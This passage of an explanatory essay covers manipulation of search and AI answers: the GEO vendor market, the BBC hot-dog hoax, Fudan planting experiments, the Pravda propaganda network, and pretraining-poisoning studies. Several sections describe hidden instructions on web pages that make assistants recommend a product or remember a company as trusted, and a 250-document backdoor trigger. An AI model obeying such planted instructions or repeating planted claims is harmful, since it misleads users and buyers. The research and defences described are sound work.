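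Their study covers one kind of query that sellers care about unusually strongly, so it cannot establish that Google as a whole was getting worse. They also could not observe what the results would have looked like without any updates. The sites were hard to classify, too. The two researchers who classified them disagreed in 12 cases about whether a site was a content farm or something better or worse, and gave the site the benefit of the doubt.

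Other evidence points to limited gains. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that the average quality of the websites Google returned did not change much after three general updates and two spam updates, though an average can hide changes for particular queries. Some results remained very poor. On 26 September 2023, the top 20 results of a search in Chinese for "USA diploma" were all spam for fake certificates, according to *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024). The sellers had exploited popular websites whose pages repeat whatever text someone puts into a link, so the advertisements appeared under trusted names.

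### Secrecy and the 2024 leak

Google has always kept the details of its ranking signals secret because sellers would use them to design new tricks. That is a sound reason to withhold information, but it doesn't justify making false statements, which a leak in 2024 suggested Google had sometimes done.

In March 2024 an automated program accidentally published internal Google documents describing 14,014 attributes, or types of data, connected with the company's search systems. The documents became widely known in May, and Google confirmed they were genuine. Google's representatives had denied or played down using clicks to rank pages, but the documents described NavBoost, a system that adjusts rankings according to what users click. A Google vice president had already testified in an antitrust trial that NavBoost had used click data since about 2005. The documents also listed a "siteAuthority"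 attribute, although Google had denied scoring the authority of whole sites.

Google's denials about clicks are harder to defend, because sworn testimony supports the documents. The case against Google on site authority is weaker. The documents gave no weights and did not show which attributes Google was still using, and Google had acknowledged in its March 2024 announcement that it used some site-wide signals. Still, SEO practitioners who had trusted their own experiments over Google's statements turned out to be right about clicks.

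Those experiments may be getting harder to run. In September 2026, Google began sending altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, according to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026). One tracking service found altered results in 8% of its pages, while the SEO company Ahrefs estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the service. Google's rules prohibit automated rank checks without permission, so it has some justification for resisting them. But Bevendorff and colleagues also gathered their results automatically, and a countermeasure that misleads SEO firms could just as easily mislead researchers studying whether Google's spam rules work.

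## The trade in influence over AI answers

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing or placing web content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in a 2023 paper. They rewrote web pages, for instance by adding statistics and citations, and *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pages became much more visible in AI-written answers. Aggarwal and colleagues started from a fixed set of pages that the model would read anyway. A seller on the open web first has to get a page into that set, which takes most of the effort.

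By 2026, companies were selling GEO by subscription. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a Fudan University paper by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), surveyed the market and found 13 providers. The English-language firms that published prices charged between $29 and $2,500 a month for their cheapest plans, while one Chinese firm charged $280 a year. Another claimed more than 800 clients. Most providers offered to monitor AI answers and write content for the client, and some also posted it on other companies' platforms. These details come from the providers' advertising and are not evidence that GEO works.

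### A hoax and some hidden instructions

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort the simplest version takes. He used his own little-visited website to publish a ranking of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower.

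Hardly anyone else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, so no other page contradicted Germain. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article naming herself champion, but the AI answer still named him. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he suggested this was because several other pages now mentioned his title, including a BBC article that called it false. If he is right, exposing the hoax helped keep it in the answers, much as news reports about Rick Santorum's complaint helped keep Dan Savage's page at the top of Google.

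When Gizmodo checked, Google's overview no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. Those corrections dealt with one famous joke, but Germain had also found commercial examples, such as an AI answer repeating a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects.

Microsoft's security researchers found companies trying to alter the notes that an AI assistant keeps about its user. Many websites now have a button that opens the reader's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Some also carried an instruction, which few readers would notice, to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. In links emailed over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one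 sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, marketed as an "SEO growth hack".

This method affects one user at a time and changes neither the model's weights nor the pages it retrieves, so somebody who tested the assistant from a fresh account would find nothing wrong. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The company sells both an assistant and security software, so it has reasons to stress both the threat and its own defences. It says it could no longer reproduce, in several cases, behaviour that people had earlier reported in its Copilot.

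### The Fudan experiments

Liu and colleagues measured how often ordinary publishing gets into AI answers. In March 2026 they put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten AI search services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin. On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of a service's ten most-cited sites. The researchers also tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found low or medium barriers to both joining and posting on 15 of them.

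In April the researchers wrote articles about an invented concept, an existing debate about technology, and an invented product. They gave each article distinctive phrases or figures that they could recognise in an answer. They published 27 articles, three on each of nine platforms, and questioned all ten services every day for a week.

| Subject | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating their distinctive claims |
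|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages overstate how well the method worked, because they cover only the services that cited an article, starting on the day each first did so. Of all 1,004 answers collected that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a distinctive claim. DeepSeek never used the articles.

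A paying client would usually want to sell a product or win an argument, but fewer than one in twenty answers on those two subjects repeated the planted claims, even after the first citation. The invented concept did better, probably because it had no competition. But the product result may be unusually weak. When the researchers invented ten more topics, including foods, places and smart-home products, nine got at least one citation or repeated claim, and 28.8% of the 2,100 answers repeated something planted. The topics differed in too many ways for the researchers to say exactly why some did better.

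Where articles appeared mattered more than how many there were. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site was noticed first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles to be noticed at all, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog were still unnoticed after a week.

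The researchers deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing the deleted pages four days later.

Finally, they bought the service themselves, paying a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms.

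That was one purchase, on a subject nobody else had written about, and the researchers confirmed a citation on only one AI service. It shows that a $14 vendor can deliver, but not how often clients get what they pay for. The wider study also has limits. The researchers wrote the questions themselves because real users' queries are private, and they avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons. A mattress seller would probably do worse because thousands of existing pages compete for the same questions, although state-backed networks can afford to publish far more than a $14 vendor.

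### Getting found matters more than page design

GEO advice often concerns page design, such as question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, or code that labels the contents for machines. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested whether these features help. Over 90 days they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about American home internet and specialist business software.

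In the home-internet data, pages with a question-and-answer block received 18% more citations than pages without one. But such blocks are more common on websites that AI services already cite heavily. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, the advantage disappeared, and so did the apparent benefit of summary boxes, author details, labelling code and faster loading. Pages still had more citations if their title or best paragraph closely matched people's questions, about 15% more for a page one standard deviation better on either measure.

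They then sent the home-internet questions to ChatGPT again through its developer interface, which shows the pages its search returned. How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while fourteen features of the pages together explained 2.8%. Search appearances had a built-in advantage in this comparison, because ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. In the smaller business-software sample the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference could have been due to chance. A good Google ranking was no substitute for appearing in ChatGPT's search, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches.

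Famous brands also have an advantage that GEO vendors can't easily sell. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand either, which suggests the name came from training. In another test, the researchers gave identical product descriptions different brand names and told the model the names were random. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

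Chen and Koudas run the monitoring platform that supplied their data, and they tested small models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. Still, their results agree with the Fudan results. A client gains more from appearing on a site the engine already searches than from redesigning its own site, which may be why some vendors post on other companies' platforms.

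### Two sellers and one assistant

If GEO works at all, a seller has to worry about rivals using it. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) built web pages for made-up cameras and, in some, hid instructions telling an AI model to recommend the camera. Bing's AI search recommended a made-up camera in 34% of answers without a hidden instruction and 59% with one. It recommended real cameras from established brands in 58%.

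They also had Bing choose between two made-up cameras, A and B. Without manipulation, Bing always recommended both. When A's page contained an instruction, Bing recommended A about 2.5 times as often as B. Suppose 100 people ask, each buys a recommended camera, and buyers split evenly when Bing recommends both. If Bing still recommends A every time but B only 40 times, A sells 80 cameras (60 when it is recommended alone, plus half of the other 40) and B sells 20.

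The researchers didn't test what happens when both sellers manipulate Bing's recommendations, so the figures for that case rest on the assumption that Bing, given two conflicting instructions, recommends nothing to 40 buyers and the sellers split the other 60. The table lists A's sales first, then B's.

| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A manipulates | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

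Suppose two camera sellers, A and B, can each manipulate an AI model's recommendations. If B stays honest, A sells 80 cameras by manipulating instead of 50. If B manipulates, A sells 30 by doing the same instead of 20. B faces the same choice, so both manipulate and sell 30 cameras each, when they could have sold 50 each by staying honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues observed a version of it with four competing pages. Honest sellers had a reason to start manipulating, but when all four did, they all lost recommendations.

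The dilemma disappears if the assistant recommends nothing when both sellers manipulate, because A would then sell nothing by joining in and 20 cameras by staying honest. Claude 3 Opus, in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated. The company can also remove the dilemma by catching manipulators and dropping them from the answers. If it catches A with probability q, A can expect to sell 80 × (1 − q) cameras by manipulating against an honest rival. That is less than the 50 it would sell honestly once q exceeds 37.5%.

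The tests date from early 2024, and the researchers had to tell Bing which website to search. Microsoft has since added protections, so the same instructions might now fail, but sellers still have the same reason to look for new ones that work.

### Telling manipulation from good writing

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well filters catch manipulation. In its test, an AI model ranks up to ten items by their descriptions, and a seller can change only its own item's description. The paper compared 15 ways of rewriting that description. The most effective method tried new wordings on the ranking model and kept what worked. It would move an item up about 1.6 places on average in a list of ten, and it took 24% of items to first place. The best of the general rewriting styles, which needed no access to the ranking model, gained about 1.1 places.

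A second AI model, used as a judge, gave manipulated descriptions higher suspicion scores than originals about nine times in ten for both methods. But a filter needs a cut-off score, and with one that wrongly flagged 6% of originals, the judge caught only 31% of those rewrites, and the rewrites kept most of their gain. If 50 of 1,000 sellers used the rewrite, the judge would catch about 16 of them and also flag 57 of the 950 honest sellers, so nearly four in five flagged sellers would be innocent.

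Adding a filter for promotional phrases removed most of the rewrites' gain, though one version of the trial-and-error method kept almost half its advantage. The filter also raised the share of original texts flagged to 10%. These results come from short lists and fairly small models, and nobody was trying to fool the judge. Nimase and colleagues also found that one method's texts gained five times as much under its developers' own test as under the shared one, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for how well GEO works.

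Li and colleagues report a more promising defence. They trained a ranking system to place rewritten pages below the originals, and gave the answering model written guidance on using the remaining sources. Across seven methods and five models, this cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the models still used honest evidence 94% as much as before. These are laboratory results, and sellers who learned how the defence worked would try to get around it.

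Fact-checking doesn't help with this kind of GEO, because a rewritten page can be entirely true. Li and colleagues treat optimization and manipulation as differing in intent rather than technique, which can make them hard to tell apart. SEO consultants have the same difficulty with Google's link rules.

### How the companies responded

Google extended its spam rules to AI answers on 15 May 2026. Its definition of spam had covered tricks for "ranking content highly". Schwartz reported in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the new wording adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Google applies its usual penalties to offending sites. The addition covers only Google Search, so it would not apply to a campaign aimed purely at ChatGPT.

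On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI features. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New AI Search Guide Calls AEO And GEO ‘Still SEO’*, site owners don't need special files for AI models, special labelling code, or text rewritten for AI. The point about labelling code matches what Chen and Koudas found. No Hacks, a newsletter on web strategy, reports that the guide also dismisses inauthentic mentions of a brand on other sites.

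Self-ranking lists are an early test of enforcement. A company publishes an article such as "best accounting software" and puts its own product first. Some companies also agree to include each other, which Search Engine Journal compared to the old link exchanges. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, Lily Ray, the SEO consultant whose tip led to Germain's hoax, described early signs that sites using these lists had lost ranking in January 2026. By March she had a list of about 30 such sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026).

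Lily Ray checked 100 searches for the best business software of various kinds on three dates between April and June. When Google's AI answer cited a list in which a company ranked itself, it left that company out of its recommendations 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Ray warned in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that such a list can promote the competitors it names instead of the company that published it.

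Ray advises companies that Google has penalised, so she gains if others fear a penalty. Her figure also lacks a comparison, and Google might have left out many of these companies whatever they published. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covered 232,000 citations on six AI services over 12 weeks and found no sustained correction. Peec AI sells software for tracking AI answers, so it also has a commercial interest. Both findings could be true, since Peec AI studied citations across several services and Ray's figure concerns recommendations on one.

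Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. The Fudan researchers disclosed their findings to all ten services. Six of them, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would consider them in future improvements. Claude was not among the ten, so its better result on the hot-dog question is weak evidence that it resists planted pages. Microsoft has published more detail about its defenses, which include filtering known manipulative prompts, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting people inspect and delete what Copilot remembers about them.

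### How much of the SEO cycle has returned

Most of the cycle repeated within three years. Researchers described GEO in 2023, vendors were selling it by early 2026, and other companies copied tactics such as the self-ranking list until Google changed its rules that May. By October, Rijo had counted four Google spam updates for the year. The cycle took longer with links. Search King was selling them in 2002, and Google's Penguin update against manipulative links came in 2012. Some of the difference is probably because companies now have rules and detection software they can extend.

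Companies may also try again to make rivals look guilty of manipulation, as some did in search by buying bad links to rivals' pages. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, text on one page could make Bing promote a second site and ignore its competitors, usually without mentioning the page responsible. An innocent company could therefore be suspected of manipulation that someone else arranged.

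Buyers of GEO have more trouble checking what they paid for than buyers of links did. A shop that bought links could look up its position on Google and see whether it had risen. But when Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same questions twice on one day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%. A client who appears in an answer can't tell from that answer whether the vendor's work was the reason, and the vendor can take credit either way.

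## Propaganda in search gaps and the Pravda network

Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking got into AI answers because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for a query with so little reliable content that whoever publishes first supplies the answer. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explains that propagandists like these gaps because, with no good pages to outrank, even a little search engine optimization can put a bad page at the top. Propagandists can also prompt searches by getting a phrase that only they use onto talk radio or into a Wikipedia article and waiting for curious people to look it up.

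Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked its Baptist church in November 2017. Within hours, people who wanted to blame the left began using Twitter and Reddit to associate the town's name, and then the gunman's, with "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. They got the association onto the first page of search results and into the suggested searches. *Newsweek* then ran a headline saying that far-right media blamed Antifa. Search engines cut the headline short, so searchers saw the accusation but not who had made it.

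Golebiewski and boyd doubted that search companies could solve the problem by removing pages, because new bad pages can fill the same gap unless somebody publishes good ones.

### The Pravda network and the grooming claim

The Pravda network is a group of Moscow-based websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that deals with foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that a year later the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, in dozens of languages.

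The Pravda network's sites publish no original articles, and nobody has an exact count of their output. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, put the total for 2024 at more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, estimated about 6,000 a day for the same year and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, as Pulse-Z reported.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project argued that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI models, not human readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) explains that this method, publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it, became known as LLM grooming. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, pointed to a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American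 fugitive who produces propaganda there. He told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Dougan's speech shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators shared it or that it works. Propagandists also have a motive to boast. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

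### Five attempts to measure the effect

In March 2025 NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to Nukta. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never launched in Ukraine.

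Four later studies produced very different numbers. Alyukov and colleagues, based mainly at the universities of Manchester and Bern, tested four chatbots with 13 questions. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers.

Demos, a British think tank, studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos chose 50 claims from the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The researchers collected 3,000 chatbot answers, according to *AI Manipulation*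 (Miller, 2026), a summary by the study's lead author.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tests two models on questions chosen because mainstream news had not covered them. The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. It came from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, which NATO accredits but does not command.

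| Study | Questions | Models | Languages | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | About 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | English | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13, of which 10 concerned narrow claims | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | English | Supporting a false claim; citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
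| Demos, July 2026 | About 50 claims from a sanctioned organisation | 5 models | English, French, German | Endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | About claims found in known data voids | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | English | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70%; 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | About the Latvian election | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Russian, English, Latvian | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6%; 9.8%; 4.0% |

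### Why the results range from 5% to 71%

Most of the difference between reported rates comes from the choice of questions. Suppose an assistant repeats a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids and 2% of answers about everything else. A researcher who asks only about data voids will report 70%. If half the questions are about data voids, the reported rate will be 36%, and if a twentieth are, it will be about 5%. All three rates are accurate for the questions asked. A user who never asks about data voids, such as obscure battlefield claims, would see a rate of 2%.

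The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids because it wanted an automated way to find state propaganda in AI answers. Its 70% figure applies only to questions about data voids, and doesn't measure how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues used a mix of questions, and the pattern is clear even in their small sample. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 came from questions adapted from NewsGuard and 20 from questions modelled on very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from the three questions about well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked.

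The wording of a question can also affect the answer. An assistant asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" may accept the premise that he did. In a separate test, ISD found that answers were more likely to include Russian state sources when the question was slanted in Russia's favour.

The researchers also counted different things. The Global Disinformation Index asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the Index says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. In one of its answers, Mistral simply said yes. The Index's 70% figure includes both kinds of answer. Among answers that repeated a false claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which is much closer to the Demos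 result.

Demos's 16.6% may be too low for readers worried about undisclosed sources rather than false statements, because a further 30.9% of the answers discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. Alyukov and colleagues raise the opposite concern about NewsGuard, which they say grouped answers that flagged a falsehood with answers that repeated it. They also criticise the company for not publishing its full set of questions.

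Some of the differences come from the models. One of the five models Demos tested was GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI said it had since retired and had offered only to developers. Chance also plays a part. Mistral was asked about Volnoye eight times and gave a different answer each time, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. The tests also rank companies differently. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims more often than the other three chatbots. A few months later, *Experiment* (2025), by the Latvian newsroom Re:Baltica, found Gemini the least reliant on Kremlin sources of the five chatbots it tested.

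Unlike the five studies, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI answers with ordinary search results. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and left them wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results left falsehoods wholly unchallenged more often than the links beneath them did. People who switch from searching to asking a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, at least in English.

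Google objected, fairly, that such questions are rare and unrepresentative, and said it had already updated some of the answers. The searches that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. As in the disputes over search suggestions, the companies quickly fixed the examples a journalist had found, but we can infer little from those fixes about other answers.

### What Latvia's Russian speakers were told

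The StratCom study is the hardest to dismiss as a test of trick questions, because it concerned an upcoming election. Assistants cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6% of answers to questions asked in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The shares also differed a lot between assistants.

Only 1% of the hostile citations were to the Pravda network, and nearly all the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers citing hostile sources did not rise as the election approached, and those sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics.

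These results count against the grooming explanation. If bulk publishing by a covert network were the main reason for the hostile citations, that network should account for far more than one in a hundred of them. A campaign aimed at the election should also have produced a rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how assistants find and select sources, not from coordinated interference. Their employer exists partly to study hostile propaganda, so it had no obvious reason to downplay the Pravda network.

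But the results don't fit the data-void explanation either, in which Alyukov and colleagues argued that chatbots cite Kremlin sites when they can find little else. In Latvia, the assistants cited Russian state sources most on topics where plenty of other material existed.

A simpler explanation is that a question in Russian leads an assistant to pages in Russian, and Russian state outlets publish a great many of them. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election supports this: 20.9% of Russian-language answers there cited hostile sources, so much of the effect appears outside Latvia too. StratCom attributes part of the remaining gap to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence. ISD's earlier test is also consistent with this explanation. Riddle reports that the language of the question made little difference to ISD's results, but none of the five languages tested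 was Russian.

The data-void explanation may still be right, because a topic may be well documented in Latvian but have little independent coverage in Russian. In that case, the assistant could search in Latvian and translate what it found, and nobody would need to write new articles about the election. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that AI tools had done something similar for him when the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

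StratCom found the answers generally factual, so 34.6% is not a rate of false answers, and a Russian ministry is the proper source for its own announcements. But the answers rarely identified sources as state-owned or state-controlled. A voter who reads an accurate summary with a link to a Russian state outlet has some reason to take the link as an endorsement, and may trust the outlet later when it lies.

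Alyukov and colleagues present grooming and data voids as competing explanations, but the two overlap, because grooming is something a publisher does and it is likely to work where there is a data void. The people who blamed Antifa for the Sutherland Springs shooting were deliberate manipulators who succeeded because of a data void. We would therefore expect to find Pravda links mainly in answers to obscure questions whether or not the network was aiming at chatbots. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the network reaches AI answers mostly on subjects few people ask about.

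### Looking up propaganda and learning it

When an assistant cites a Pravda page, it has usually found the page through retrieval, so the citation is not evidence that the page influenced the model's training. Press coverage often confused retrieval with training. Meduza wrote in its headline that the network was flooding "training data", but quoted a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data".

Retrieval can pick up a new page within hours and drop it as easily, while the effects of training on a page appear months later and are hard to undo. Readers and researchers can often trace a retrieved claim through a link in the answer, but a claim learned in training comes with no link.

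A tester can separate the two by asking the same question with web search on and off, or by asking about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The claim about Volnoye dated from July 2026 and models were repeating it by August, so they almost certainly got it from web search. The other studies also relied heavily on citations or on chatbots connected to the web. None of the five shows that the Pravda network has changed the answers a model gives without searching.

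Blocking bad sources during retrieval is easy, but it may not improve the answers. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show whether blocking helps, but Golebiewski and boyd had predicted a similar result for search engines, because removing bad pages from a void does not add good ones.

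Reliable pages can help both in search results and in training data. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Like propagandists, fact-checkers can therefore influence training, but they can do so openly.

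If the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 averaged 500 tokens each, they would contain 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.018% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The real share would probably be much lower, because the network republishes other people's articles and developers remove duplicates. The remaining articles would cover thousands of subjects, so any one claim would make up a tiny share of the training set.

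### Why 250 documents are not enough to plant a belief

A tiny share of a model's training data can sometimes be enough to change its behavior. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of different sizes and mixed a few harmful documents into the pretraining data. From these documents, a model learned to produce gibberish when given a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

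The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In this experiment, success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to attack.

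It doesn't follow that 250 articles could make a model say Ukraine started the war. Nothing else in the training data affected what the model learned to write after the trigger phrase, whereas millions of pages discuss the war, and most of them would make that claim less likely. Google bombs had the same limit, since links that worked for "miserable failure" would have done little for "president".

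A propagandist also needs the belief to appear when people ask ordinary questions in their own words, whereas the gibberish appeared only after one exact phrase. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so they didn't have to get the documents past a crawler or a quality filter. They tested the models before any post-training, and in a related experiment they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

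In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the one a propagandist faces. They first estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites would end up in training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, then ran the pages through the filters that developers of an open model had used. About 0.13% of the web pages they sampled would have carried the planted text into the final collection. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in that collection.

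The researchers then tested whether planted opinions change a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text of which between 0.001% and 0.1% had been planted to favour one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples then removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and larger ones kept less than 15%.

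So planting an opinion is possible, but it seems to take more text than planting gibberish, and the effect seems less durable. Even the smallest share of planted text that Graf and colleagues used would be 100 million tokens in a collection of 10 trillion, over 200 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. That comparison assumes that the effect on opinions depends on the percentage of planted text rather than the absolute amount, which their experiment did not settle. A preference between two aircraft makers is also easier to shift than a view of a war. Companies pay attention to disputed political questions in post-training, while the post-training in this experiment did not target the planted preferences.

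Opinions that an attacker plants in web pages can survive processing that removes planted gibberish. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A false claim in plain English is also harder to filter out than a page of random characters, because it looks much like any other sentence on the web.

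## Google Shopping, publishers and the demand for equal treatment

Google runs shopping, hotel, flight and map services, so it competes with many of the websites it ranks. In 1998 Brin and Page warned that a search engine could quietly lower its competitors' scores. From 2006, competitors claimed that Google was doing this, and they asked regulators to legally require it to rank fairly.

### From a spam filter to a €2.42 billion fine

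Adam and Shivaun Raff launched Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2006. Within days, one of Google's automatic spam filters had pushed it far down the rankings. Such filters can classify a site made up mostly of other shops' listings as low-quality. Because Google had its own price-comparison service, the Raffs thought it was suppressing a rival. In November 2009 they complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and the Commission opened formal proceedings a year later.

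The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a decision first, closing its inquiry in January 2013 after 19 months. Its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, saw some evidence that Google was trying to eliminate competition. But he concluded that Google had given its own products more prominence mainly to improve the user experience, according to Out-Law's *Google to change advertising practices but US regulators find no bias*. Google promised the FTC that websites could keep their content out of its specialised services, such as local business listings, without losing their place in ordinary search. Publishers later asked for much the same option for AI answers.

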